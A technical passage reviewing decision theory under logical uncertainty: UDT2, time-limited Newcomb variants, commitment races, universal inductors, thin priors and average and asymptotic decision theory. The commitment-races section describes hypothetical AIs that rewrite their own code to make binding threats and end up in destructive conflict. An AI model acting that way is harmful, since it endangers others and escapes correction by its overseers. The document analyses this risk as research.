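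He did not have a precise formulation, but he suggested one way it might work. The agent has a "math intuition module", an unspecified component that keeps refining its beliefs about mathematics. (A logical inductor could play this part, though logical inductors came five years later.) Let S be the agent's current program and X its input. The agent repeats the following steps:

1. Run the module for a period.
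2. Interrupt it, and ask about the consequences of "S, given X, becomes T at time t" for every program T, where t is the time at which the interrupt ends.
3. Run the T with the highest expected utility on X.

In symbols, the agent chooses the program T for which

E_t[U | S, given X, becomes T at time t]

is highest. One of the programs amounts to "let the module run for another period and ask again". The agent goes on thinking for as long as this option has the highest expected utility, so nobody needs to give it a deliberation length. Because the time t is part of the condition, its estimates can also reflect how others respond to a quick or a slow decision.

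Dai thought that UDT2 would also handle the problem that had led him to UDT 1.1. In that problem, Omega tells an agent that there are now two copies of it and that it is copy number 1 of 2. Each copy picks option A or option B without talking to the other. If they pick different options, each gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent succeeds because it is instructed to choose a whole policy before it uses its number. A UDT2 agent doesn't need that instruction, because it can become the program "pick A if the number is 1, and otherwise pick B", as long as the module predicts that the other copy will become the same program. If the other copy instead became the program "pick B if the number is 1, and otherwise pick A", both would pick A and get nothing.

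### Newcomb problems with counted steps

The time an agent takes can matter even when its final answer is the same. Dai made this point in April 2010, in reply to Vladimir Nesov, who wanted to describe an agent's environment as a function of its strategy. Dai gave two variants of Newcomb's problem in which the environment can't be described that way.

In one, Omega simulates the agent exactly for 10¹⁰⁰ steps. It predicts "one box" if and only if the simulation gives that answer within those steps. The agent itself has 10²⁰⁰ free steps in which to choose. With the usual amounts in the boxes, the payoffs are:

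| What the agent does | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box within 10¹⁰⁰ steps | $1,000,000 |
| Takes only the opaque box later | $0 |
| Takes both boxes at any time | $1,000 |

An agent that makes full use of its free time can't get the million, however good its reasons are. A quick agent and a slow one can have the same policy, meaning the same action for each observation, and still receive different amounts. The formula for UDT 1.1 rates policies in this sense, so it gives both agents the same rating.

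The other variant rewards an agent for being slow. Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. Omega has already used 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and whatever computational short cuts it could find, to predict the agent's choice, and has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to take. The agent has 10¹⁰⁰ + 10⁵⁰ steps and doesn't know Omega's source code. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, the agent's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × (1 − q). An agent that quickly settles on a box will probably get nothing. If Omega can only guess at random, the agent's expected winnings are $999,999.

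Dai wrote that he thought UDT2 solved both of these problems and Agent Simulates Predictor, but he left out the details. In the first variant, an early interrupt might let the agent take one box while Omega's simulation is still running, provided the agent already understands the rules. In the second, the agent might become a program that spends nearly all its steps on a calculation with no known shortcut, then uses the result to pick a box.

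### When early beliefs are wrong about themselves

As with policy selection, the option of thinking longer protects the agent only if its early beliefs reflect how poor those beliefs are. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski pointed out that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which updateless decision theory is supposed to avoid. He did not think UDT2 solved this problem "in a nice way".

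A small example shows what can go wrong. A contract wins $1,000 if a certain large number is prime and loses $1,000 if it isn't. The agent can't cancel the contract once it has signed. It can sign now or think for another period, which costs $10. If that period settles the question, it will sign only if the number is prime. If not, it will sign anyway. Here are three possible sets of early beliefs:

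| Probability that the number is prime | Probability that another period settles it | Value of signing now | Value of thinking first | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | $600 | $790 | Thinks |
| 80% | 1% | $600 | $592 | Signs |
| 99.9% | 100% | $998 | $989 | Signs |

Suppose the number isn't prime and another period would have settled the question. The agent in the top row loses $10, and the other two lose $1,000. The agent in the middle row knows as much about the number as the agent that waits, but it misjudges what its own next period of computation would achieve. It would have waited if it had given that period more than a 5% chance of settling the question.

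The logical induction criterion allows all three rows at an early stage. Frequent interrupts add to the danger, because the agent has to resist every bad commitment and cannot undo a mistake. If it has an independent 2% chance of making a bad commitment at each of its first 100 interrupts, it has an 87% chance of making at least one.

So someone still has to choose the time of the first interrupt. In the Newcomb problem with a 10¹⁰⁰-step simulation, the first interrupt has to come after the agent's beliefs have become sensible but before the simulation ends. UDT2 lets the agent wait longer than its designer planned, but doesn't protect it from interrupts that come too early.

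### The regress of deciding how to decide

Economists had already met a version of this difficulty. One way to model people who can't work everything out is to assume that calculation takes time and effort, and that they choose the decision procedure that best balances these against its benefits. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, asks why someone who can't find the best action should be able to find the best procedure. If they use another procedure to choose the procedure, the same question comes up again, and so on without end.

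In his example, an agent can choose $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) might be 0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. The agent can read the definition of f without knowing its value. If it gives "prime" a probability of one half, the expected value of f(1) is $100. Learning the answer first would raise its expected winnings to $150, so it should pay up to $50 to find out. If it knows that only about one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime, and has no reason to think this one is special, it should just take f(1), because finding out would gain it only about 9 cents on average. But it may not know how rare primes are, how hard the test is, or whether its calculator can run it. It could buy a book of algorithms, but it would first have to decide whether the book was worth buying.

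Lipman represents the agent's uncertainty by a set of states of the world. Some may be logically impossible, such as a state in which a composite number is prime. Computing eliminates states. Let D₀ be the set of actions and S₀ the states that bear on them. D₁ contains these actions and every procedure that computes something about S₀ before acting. The agent may also be unsure about the new procedures, such as what resources they use, so the model needs more states, S₁. These states give the agent new things to compute, which leads to D₂, and so on.

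The regress stops if the construction reaches a fixed point, where the set of options D contains every way to learn about the set of states S, and S covers all the agent's uncertainty about D. The agent can then take the option in D that looks best, without a further decision about how to choose.

The finite levels don't usually reach a fixed point. For example, one procedure performs a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on. No finite level contains this procedure, but it becomes available once we combine them all. Lipman therefore uses infinite ordinals to continue the construction beyond the finite levels, and proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point. He has to limit how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about in one computation, because otherwise the agent could test whether the true state belonged to any given set of states. There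 would then be more tests than states, so the states could not capture the uncertainty about all of the tests.

The modeller climbs these levels, not the agent, so the agent doesn't need infinite time to think. The theorem doesn't show how to build the fixed point, though. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, and Lipman allows them to be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". He notes that they may depend on how a problem is laid out. An agent with a list of 45,000 strategies may notice that the second is always better than the first, but may miss this if the better strategy is in row 20,000. No procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself, either.

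UDT2 merges the levels in a similar way, since the programs the agent can become include ones that keep thinking about which program to become. Lipman's theorem is some evidence that such a choice makes sense, but not that it will be a good one. The agents in the contract example that sign too early are choosing the option that looks best to them, as his model requires.

Bayesian decision theory assumes that the agent's options are given. In *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, the philosopher Igor Douven (2002) argues that this leaves out features of the situation that matter to our verdict on the eventual decision, and that a recognizably Bayesian account can include them. For instance, we might criticize a person who took the better of two jobs without looking for a third, even though the choice between those two was correct. UDT2 formally considers every program,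 but a real agent has to think of K before it can become K. An agent that commits before then may be open to the same criticism, even if it chose correctly among the programs it had thought of.

Lipman's result deals with the threat of an infinite regress, and Douven's deals with where the options come from. Neither gives the agent early beliefs that are accurate enough for it to decide when to stop.

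### Son of X

A UDT2 agent picks a program and hands control to it. An agent with another decision theory can do the same if it can rewrite itself. In this literature, "Son of X" means the agent that agent X would turn itself into or build as its replacement. The Son of a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box, as long as the causal agent rewrites itself early enough to affect the prediction.

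One complaint is that "Son of X" names a successor without describing it. To find out what Son of X would do, we have to work out which program X would choose and then what that program does, and we may understand the program much less well than X. It is also unclear why we should want such an agent. If we had a good argument for the successor's decision rule, we could state and defend the rule without mentioning X. For example, we can explain why an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging by comparing the expected values of its policies under its prior. If we know only that X would build an agent that pays, we still need a reason to accept X's judgement at the time it built the agent.

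If X has unlimited computing power, someone who only wants to build an agent that works might reasonably not be troubled by this. If we trust X to make good decisions, we should trust its choice of successor, and if we don't, we have a problem whatever we call the successor. But an agent that is still computing has to choose its successor at some stage. It might build one program at stage 10 and quite another at stage 1,000, so "Son of X" is incomplete until someone specifies a stage.

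The same gap affects logical updatelessness, in which an early stage decides how to use the results of later computations, as in policy selection. A limited agent that expects to gain computing power and can rewrite itself makes the same kind of decision when it chooses its successor. On this description, a logically updateless version of X is the same agent as Son of X, and calling it "updateless" doesn't specify when X should choose or which decision theory X should use.

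Needing a different successor may also count against X. Demski writes in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to another one. He calls consistency in this sense a rather strict condition on rationality, and gives causal decision theory as an example of a theory that fails it because of Newcomb's problem.

### Races to commit

So far, the main danger of choosing early has been choosing badly. When several agents can each learn what the others have committed to, choosing early also has a reward, which can be large enough to make them accept that danger.

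In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 5 each | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A goes straight | A gets 10, B gets 2 | −100 each |

A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches gets 10, because the other can then only choose between 2 and −100. But if both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash.

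Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B has committed to going straight without knowing what A will do. If A also commits to going straight, its expected payoff is 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q. If A waits to see what B has done, it gets 2 if B has committed and, say, 5 if B hasn't, for an expected payoff of 2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 3q. Committing is better if q is below about 4.7%.

If q rises by one percentage point with each period that A spends thinking, A has only a few periods in which it can profitably commit, and it must put off examining any doubts about its estimate of q until it is too late. If A and B each estimate q at 1% because each believes it is the faster of the two, each expects 8.9 from committing and 4.97 from waiting, so both commit and get −100.

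Demski describes an updateless agent as one that wants the option of moving first in every game. The agent thinks this option can't hurt, because it can always use its first move to wait. It has an advantage over opponents that respond to what they learn, because it can bully them in Chicken or commit to ignoring their bullying, and they have to adapt. Two updateless agents can't both have this advantage. In what Demski called "a race to make the most uninformed decision", each wants to know how the other's behaviour depends on its own and then choose the best policy for dealing with it, without first learning what the other has chosen.

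He pointed out that the agents in this race face more complicated decisions with less time to make them. Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one action, and choosing how to choose policies is harder still. Yet an agent that wants others to take its commitments into account must choose quickly and in a simple, predictable way.

Agents that fix their policies before looking at anything also have little basis for predicting each other. Most accounts of how players arrive at an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, have them learn from repeated play, real or imagined. These agents have no such record to learn from. Each can reasonably assume that its copies start from the same prior, but has no good reason to assume this about strangers. Demski compares choosing a policy this way to theories of justice that ask people to choose rules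 from behind a "veil of ignorance", as though they didn't know their own place in society. Separate agents, however, can't check that they are choosing from the same state of ignorance.

A commenter on Demski's post doubted that others could exploit an agent for thinking longer. In the game of Chicken, the commenter argued, the agent can deliberately crash into an opponent that has committed to never swerving, and an opponent that foresees this won't make the commitment. Another commenter replied by imagining a human playing against an agent that searches for proofs and has enough computing power to simulate the human's decision. The human decides not to swerve. The agent proves this, treats it as a fixed fact and swerves. To crash on purpose, it would have to disregard something it had proved, and there is no general method for building an agent that does this in the right cases. The first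 commenter accepted that the human would win, provided the human assumed that the agent's axioms were consistent.

According to another comment, there may be no best way to play. In Chicken, the best reply is to go straight against a driver who always swerves and to swerve against one who never does. Whether an agent has a good decision theory may therefore depend on which other agents it is likely to meet.

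### How bad could a race be?

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the problem its usual name in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents he calls consequentialists, which look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their situation came about. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, even one made only to get it to give in. In a group of such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the rest.

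"First" here refers to each agent's own order of learning about the others, not to clock time. At each point, an agent adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far. It could therefore lose the race to an agent that doesn't exist yet, if it works out that agent's commitment before making its own.

Kokotajlo's main example has two AIs that think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullies. They define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later the AIs meet and find themselves locked into a war.

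The two standards often agree but can differ by a lot. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide, the second can keep at most $50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of the most it could get ($100 for the first and $50 for the second), or about $66.67 and $33.33. If the first agent has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about $116.67, and each sees the other as a bully.

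Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to make these commitments may not foresee the trouble. They would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each benefits from committing a little earlier than the others, so they may commit while they still understand too little to foresee it. Another objection is that costly fights and threats are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code, that concern for its reputation may restrain it less, and that such things do happen among humans, especially where no authority prevents them. A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to be persuaded by "commit now before the others do" would be persuaded by many other silly arguments and be too incompetent to do harm. He hopes so but wouldn't count on it. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from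 then on, and he is now glad he had no way to make this binding.

He was not certain that commitment races are a big problem. They depend on agents that give in once they learn of a commitment, and an agent can follow a different rule. In the example with $100, the second agent could accept a demand for $66.67 with a probability slightly below 75%. The first agent would then expect slightly less than the $50 it would get by asking for what the second considers fair, so it would gain nothing by asking for more. The second agent would expect about $25, less than the $33.33 it would get by always giving in but more than it would get from a war.

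This rule deters an opponent that adjusts its demands to the response it expects. It does not deter one that committed early to demanding $66.67 because it expected most agents to give in, and now refuses to reconsider for fear of weakening its position. The agent must also adopt the rule before it learns too much about such opponents, or it may decide that giving in is better.

A waiting period might prevent some of the crashes. Agents would announce commitments that were not yet binding, and after a fixed delay each would confirm or withdraw its own. An agent could make that choice conditional on what the others did. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight could then both withdraw. But the agents would need a mechanism that they all accepted, and they might race to confirm.

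An agent could also make only a modest early commitment, which is to keep computing but put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it has found a good rule for bargaining. This would let its beliefs improve without exposing it to other agents' threats. However, it would have to know which computations to put off, and it may find it hard to learn how bargaining works without also learning what the other side will demand.

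## Can a prior over mathematics or a sequence of problems replace the time parameter?

Policy selection and UDT2 both rely on the agent's beliefs at some early stage, which must be neither too early nor too late. Other proposals try to avoid choosing a stage. Some give the agent a single prior over mathematics and derive its later beliefs by conditioning, as for an ordinary Bayesian. Others judge a strategy by its results over a long sequence of similar problems, so that what the agent has worked out about the current problem hardly affects the choice.

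### A prior that contains no mathematics

To treat a digit of pi like an ordinary coin, an updateless agent would need a probability distribution that contains no mathematics. Its belief in a sentence φ would then be φ's probability conditional on the theorems it has proved so far.

A simple prior over mathematics decides whether each sentence is true by a separate fair coin flip, then conditions on the laws of logic. One law is that φ and "not φ" have opposite truth values, which two fair coins satisfy half the time. Ten such pairs all satisfy it with probability 1/1,024, and infinitely many with probability 0, so the conditional probabilities are undefined. According to *The two update problem part 3*, conditioning on logic fails for both this distribution and the Solomonoff distribution, which favours strings of bits that short programs can produce. It works for a version of the Solomonoff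 distribution whose programs can consult an oracle (an imaginary device that answers questions no program can), but no program can approximate the result.

Soon after "Logical Induction" appeared, Garrabrant proposed a better candidate, the universal inductor. This is a logical inductor whose deductive process never proves anything. It assigns probabilities to claims about an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and because it receives no information about the string, the bits can stand for anything. If each bit stands for the truth of one sentence in a list, conditioning P_n on the theorems of Peano arithmetic found by day n gives a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and conditioning the same P_n on theorems of ZFC gives one over ZFC.

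An ordinary logical inductor has to obey the laws of probability only in the limit. A universal inductor obeys them at every stage, which makes conditional probabilities easier to work with. It also avoids the trouble with the coin flips, because it conditions on finitely many theorems at a time, and its limit P_∞ gives every finite string of bits a positive probability.

Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent on this prior. One part of the agent computes for a while and outputs a list of logical facts. Another part chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every list that the first part might output. It groups the possible strings by the policy the agent has in each, calculates the expected utility within each group, and picks the policy from the group where it is highest. The agent applies this policy to the actual list. This is UDT 1.1 with the results of computations in place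 of observations.

### Why pi does not stay uncertain

Garrabrant presented the attempt as a failure. To pay in the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent needs a prior that gives significant weight to the digit being odd when it is in fact even. A universal inductor gives this almost no weight, because a short program prints the digits of pi.

P_∞ gives a positive probability to the infinite string of pi's bits. Suppose this probability is 0.001 and the probability of the first million bits is 0.00101. Conditional on those million bits, the probability that all later bits also match pi is 0.001/0.00101, or about 99%. Conditioning on more of pi's bits brings this closer to 100%. A string that follows pi for a long time and then departs is more complicated, because the program that prints it must also specify where to depart. If this takes 30 extra bits, the Solomonoff distribution gives the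 altered string roughly a billionth of the weight it gives to pi.

This happens even if nobody tells the inductor that the string obeys arithmetic. Garrabrant concluded that universal inductors model uncertainty about which theory is true, which differs from uncertainty about what a computation will output. A universal inductor can forever give an intermediate probability to a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, but at any sufficiently advanced stage it gives claims about a particular digit of pi probabilities near 0 or 1. He reserved the term "logical updatelessness" for being updateless about computations and called the uncertainty about theories mostly a distraction. A commenter defended the earlier work on complete theories as a useful analogy, since asking what an oracle would output is a bit like asking what a very long computation would output, but agreed that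 it was time to move on.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* works out how an agent that uses P_∞ would behave in a small version of the mugging. Omega pays $2 if a distant bit of pi has one value and asks for $1 if it has the other. The agent has seen a long opening stretch of pi and is almost certain of the distant bit. If the bit has the value that earns $2, a policy of paying is worth almost $2, because the agent is nearly sure that Omega won't ask for the $1. If the bit has the other value, the policy is worth almost −$1, so the agent refuses. The agent therefore collects the $2 when the bit has the first value and never pays the $1, which *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls the best outcome.

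This favorable result depends on how Omega works out what the agent would have done if the bit had been different. The agent would have refused if its own calculation of the bit had changed too. Omega can alter the calculations it recognizes, but a universal inductor has traders that calculate pi by every efficient method, including methods nobody has invented, encrypted calculations, and calculations that check themselves for tampering. Changing all of them consistently would mean changing the rest of mathematics.

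Suppose the real bit is the one that earns $2, and two agents both believe this. In the first agent, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega fails to recognize. When Omega simulates this agent in a world with the other bit, the simulated agent still believes in the true bit. It expects a policy of paying to cost almost nothing, so it pays, and the real agent earns the reward. In the second agent, Omega alters most of the calculations, so the simulated agent believes in the false bit and refuses to pay, and the real agent gets nothing. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards details of how the agent thinks rather than what it does. An agent that wants the money can try to influence Omega's simulation, but it has no good reason to care about impossible mathematics for its own sake.

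### Thin priors

Universal inductors have a further flaw as priors: their beliefs depend on the stage n as well as on the theorems they condition on. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen considers a universal inductor conditioned on just enough axioms to define pi, and asks for the probability that pi's 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit is 1. At stage 10, the inductor can do no better than about 50%. By stage 10¹⁰⁰, it gives a probability close to 0 or 1 under the same axioms, because some traders have computed the digit. The inductor has updated "behind the scenes", and we can't recover what it would have believed if the computation had come out the other way.

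Benson-Tilsen describes the resulting conflict as a change in what the agent cares about. While the digit is unknown, the agent weighs worlds in which it is odd against worlds in which it is even. After computing that it is even, the agent may give no weight to the odd worlds, and so has different goals from its earlier self. A "thin prior" would let the agent learn from computation without this change. It would need to do the following:

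- It should be easy enough to compute that the agent can refine it by thinking longer without building in new mathematical facts. A prior builds in a fact when it starts to penalize worlds in which the fact is false.
- It should give sensible answers about what each policy would lead to.
- It should let the agent use the results of long computations, at least through the policies it recommends.
- It should tell us something about how the agent will behave over its whole life.

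The last requirement separates a thin prior from a "small" prior, an idea Benson-Tilsen tentatively attributes to Christiano. A small prior is a finite state of belief that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. The results determine what it computes after that, and so on. Such an agent is trivially stable, but we can say only that it does whatever looked best at one moment. This is close to Son of X and doesn't specify which moment to use. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior if it could learn from later computation and we understood it well enough.

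A thin prior need not be an ordinary probability distribution. It could be a rule that takes a set o of supposed results of computations and returns probabilities P[o]. If these always satisfied

P[o and ψ](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ),

the rule would amount to conditioning a single distribution. Benson-Tilsen would allow it to break this equation, as a causal decision theorist does when supposing an act without revising beliefs about the act's causes. The agent could then suppose that a digit is odd without having to conclude that arithmetic is broken.

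The prior may also contain some mathematics from the start. If it contains the first million digits of pi, the agent will refuse muggings on those digits, but this won't conflict with what it would have preferred at any earlier stage, because it was never unsure of them. Benson-Tilsen sees no harm in this. The designer still has to choose which facts to build in, but this is more flexible than picking a stage. P_n contains whatever the traders happened to have computed by day n, while a thin prior could in principle contain the rules of Omega's game and leave out a digit that is much easier to compute.

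Nobody has constructed such a prior, and Benson-Tilsen was unsure that the problem had a purely mathematical answer, since what counts as a reasonable supposition may depend partly on human judgement. He also found it philosophically puzzling, asking "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" A commenter agreed that the correct prior might be subjective but expected a solution if we only ask for one that is "not actively bad". The commenter was more worried about hidden updating as a flaw in the beliefs themselves. Some traders might make bad predictions on purpose to influence what the agent does, so we couldn't trust a logical inductor's judgement at any finite stage, even long after it had learned every fact we know.

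Work on updatelessness can set this problem aside by taking the prior as given. *Open-minded updatelessness* extends updateless choice to agents that become aware of possibilities they had never considered. It requires a separate theory to supply the prior for each state of awareness and does not address in detail how to set priors over logical facts.

### Forgetting a chosen fact

An agent could un-update, which means starting from what it knows now and pretending not to know one particular thing, instead of looking for a state of belief that comes before all mathematics. The idea comes up in the comments on Demski's *An approach to logically updateless decisions* (2017), where a commenter suggests that it may have come from Garrabrant. Demski describes it as choosing a specific fact to ignore and backing up the inductor accordingly.

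In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent would un-update on the digit's parity, return to a probability of one half, and find that a policy of paying is worth $4,950. It would keep everything else it knows, including the rules of the game. This seems to avoid choosing a policy either at an early stage, when the agent's beliefs are terrible, or at a late one, when it knows too much.

A logical inductor doesn't store its facts separately, though. Suppose it works out the digit at stage 1,000,000 and learns at stage 1,500,000 that Omega asks only about even digits. Going back to a stage before 1,000,000 removes both facts, so the agent pays. Lowering only the probability of "the digit is even" doesn't work either, because the agent still believes that the digit is 8 and can immediately infer that it is even.

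Someone also has to decide which facts the agent should ignore. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a useful example, in which Omega bases a mugging on one random bit and the agent may first look at another. If the auxiliary bit is 1, the mugging bit is 1 with probability 0.75, and if the auxiliary bit is 0, the mugging bit is 0 with probability 0.75. Omega pays $2 on a 1 if the agent would hand over $1 on a 0. Always being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. Being willing to pay only when the auxiliary bit is 1 is worth

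0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents.

So the agent should use the auxiliary bit and be updateless only about the mugging bit, provided Omega leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged when it imagines a different mugging bit. If Omega changes the auxiliary bit too, the agent does better to choose its policy before looking. *Doubts about Updatelessness* proves a version of this for ordinary probability. The agent should update on everything that stays the same in Omega's alternative scenario, then choose a policy for the rest. As a rule for un-updating, this means ignoring only what Omega varies, but it assumes the agent knows what that is.

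*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why being updateless about mathematics is harder than being updateless about observations. In simple models of ordinary updateless choice, the agent has unlimited computing power from the start. It can write out a table of the best action for everything it might observe (about a million rows for 20 yes-or-no observations), and its later selves only have to look up the answer.

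An agent that learns mathematics becomes more capable than the earlier self whose wishes it is supposed to carry out. The earlier self can't write a table covering every mathematical discovery, so it has to hand control to a complicated program that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant groups this with other cases of "robust delegation", in which a limited agent has to direct a more powerful one. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.

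Garrabrant argues that past and future selves can avoid conflict only if a single agent is always in control. That agent must be simple enough for the early selves to follow, and the later selves must use all their extra power on its behalf. A thin prior might fill this role, since every self could compute it. But it would replace the time parameter only if the later selves kept following it instead of their own better-informed beliefs.

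### Judging strategies by their average

Demski's average decision theory instead considers a sequence of problems. He observes that handing over $100 gains nothing when a particular digit is even, but always paying does well over many consecutive digits. The agent can recognize this even if it knows every digit.

The theory starts from a sequence of decision problems and a finite set of strategies. For each strategy B, let Avg_n(B) be the average utility the agent would have received over the first n problems if it had followed B in all of them. The agent also needs a tolerance ε, which is greater than zero. On problem n, it does the following:

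1. It looks up the strategy X that it used on the previous problem.
2. It computes Avg_(n−1)(B) for every strategy B.
3. If another strategy's average exceeds X's by more than ε, it switches to that strategy. Otherwise it keeps X.
4. It does what the chosen strategy recommends for problem n.

Without the tolerance, the agent might switch back and forth forever between two strategies with nearly equal averages.

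The mugging can be played on successive decimal digits of pi, which begin 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5. An agent that would pay earns $10,000 for each of the seven odd digits and loses $100 for each of the three even ones. Over these ten digits, paying averages ($70,000 − $300)/10 = $6,970 and refusing averages $0. If odd and even digits are equally common in the long run, the average for paying tends to $4,950. An agent that starts by refusing and has a tolerance of $100 would switch to paying at the second digit and never switch back.

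A single digit can change an average over a million digits by at most about one cent, so the agent chooses the same strategy whether or not it has computed the digit it faces. A commenter described this as introducing artificial uncertainty. Demski replied that it was more like pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing, and that it differed from un-updating because the agent estimates the average with the latest stage of the inductor.

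To compute Avg_n(B), the agent has to know what it would have received if it had followed B, even if it never did. This is difficult to determine, so Demski assumes a trusted set of axioms that settles such questions, which also amounts to assuming that the 5-and-10 problem is solved. He wanted to find out whether solving that problem would make logical updatelessness achievable.

### The convergence theorem

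Demski proves that this agent eventually does about as well as the best of its strategies, under a condition he calls tail-dependence. Two strategies are convergent if they choose the same action on every problem after some point. A sequence is tail-dependent if any two convergent strategies have the same long-run average whenever either has one.

This allows one decision to affect later payoffs as long as the effect eventually fades. For example, each payoff might depend on the agent's previous two actions. But suppose the first problem offers a lever that adds $10 to every later payoff. Two strategies that differ only in whether they pull the lever are convergent, yet their long-run averages differ by $10, so the sequence is not tail-dependent. Average decision theory does not take such lasting effects into account, which Demski considers a problem.

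The theorem says that if the sequence is tail-dependent and every strategy's average tends to a limit, then the agent's own average also tends to a limit, which is at most ε below the highest of these. The proof has three steps:

1. After some point, every strategy's average stays within ε/2 of its limit. From then on, the agent switches only to a strategy with a higher limit, because a gap of more than ε between two averages can't come from errors of at most ε/2 on each side. The set of strategies is finite, so the switching must stop.
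2. The agent then follows a single strategy X forever. The agent and X are convergent, so by tail-dependence they have the same long-run average.
3. If another strategy's limit were more than ε above X's, its average would eventually exceed X's by more than ε, and the agent would switch again. So no strategy's limit is that high.

Demski writes in his own version that the agent never switches again once the averages have settled. In fact, it could switch a few more times, but not forever, so the theorem still holds.

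If the averages are too hard to compute, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates of them, which tend to the same limits. The theorem then holds however slowly the true values become computable, but it doesn't restrict the agent's behavior before its estimates become good. Applying the theorem to pi also leaves a gap, because nobody has proved that the proportion of odd digits tends to a limit, let alone that the limit is one half, though mathematicians expect both.

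### Choosing the sequence

Average decision theory has no f(n), but it needs a sequence of problems, and the agent's choice can depend on the sequence. If the same mugging is restricted to problems where the digit is even, Omega asks for $100 every time, so paying averages −$100 and refusing averages $0. With a tolerance below $100, the agent learns to refuse. The problem for the 10,000th digit, which is 8, is identical in both sequences, but the agent pays only in the original one.

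If a fraction r of the digits in a sequence are odd, the average for paying is 10,100r − 100 dollars. This is the earlier formula for the value of committing to pay, with r in place of the probability p:

| Problems in the sequence | Fraction of odd digits | Average for paying |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi in order, if odd and even are equally common | 1/2 | +$4,950 |
| One odd digit for every 199 even ones | 1/200 | −$49.50 |
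| Even digits only | 0 | −$100 |

Demski notes that the sequence plays much the same role as the prior in updateless decision theory, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. Someone who chooses the sequence can make the agent either pay or refuse to pay.

Demski considered whether an agent could do well on many sequences at once. This seems possible if none is a subsequence of another, but the mugging violates this condition because the even digits are a subsequence of all the digits. He suggested choosing the broader sequence when there is no information to the contrary, as people often do with priors. This is a reasonable default, but if Omega asks only about even digits, an agent that uses the broader sequence will lose $100 every time. Demski didn't expect to find a good "universal problem sequence". He was also sceptical that the theory could do without the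 tolerance or the restriction to finitely many strategies.

Despite these limits, he thought the approach had "the right flavor", because convergence to the best strategy seemed about the best guarantee a decision theory could offer under logical uncertainty. He later judged policy selection an improvement. Demski said when he introduced that method that it produces updateless-like behaviour without placing the problem arbitrarily in a sequence. However, it does so by reintroducing f(n), and the choice of f(n) is also arbitrary.

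### Asymptotic decision theory

An agent can also learn from a sequence of problems without judging strategies by their average. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with finite lists of strategies and models of its environment. Each model, called an embedder, is a function from strategies to payoffs. In each round, the agent assesses the models with a logical inductor that soon learns the actual payoffs.

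The agent first applies a "reality filter". It estimates the payoff a model would return for the agent itself and compares this with the payoff it expects in reality. If the two differ by more than a tolerance, which shrinks towards zero over time, it sets the model aside. Among the remaining models, it chooses the one with the highest payoff for an agent that optimizes for it, and follows the strategy that looks best in that model. If the actual payoff is lower than the model predicted, the model becomes less likely to pass the filter in later rounds.

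This solves Agent Simulates Predictor. The true model puts each strategy both in the agent's place and in the predictor's forecast, so "always take one box" returns $1,000,000 and "always take both" returns $1,000. If the agent learns to use this model, it takes one box. It also does not need random trials.

The same agent refuses to pay in the mugging once the inductor has learned that the digit is even, because the agent compares only the payoffs it expects from the current problem. One proposed fix is to use a little computing power to choose a strategy and more to carry it out. This is policy selection again, and someone has to decide how little computing power to use for the choice.

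The designer also has to choose the two lists, and the list of models can't safely be infinite. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock. The agent has one model in which the button gives a reward every time, another in which it gives one shock and then rewards forever, another in which it gives two shocks first, and so on. However many shocks the agent receives, there is a model that fits its experience and in which the next press brings a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

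The theory's guarantees are weak even with finite lists. The original paper on asymptotic decision theory included a theorem that optimizing for a model does at least as well as any strategy on the list, but *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives counterexamples. In one, Omega predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent values it at $10. In each round, the agent can work out that the other box would have paid $1,000, so it ends up taking each box almost equally often. Either fixed choice appears worth about $500 a round, but the agent gets about $5.

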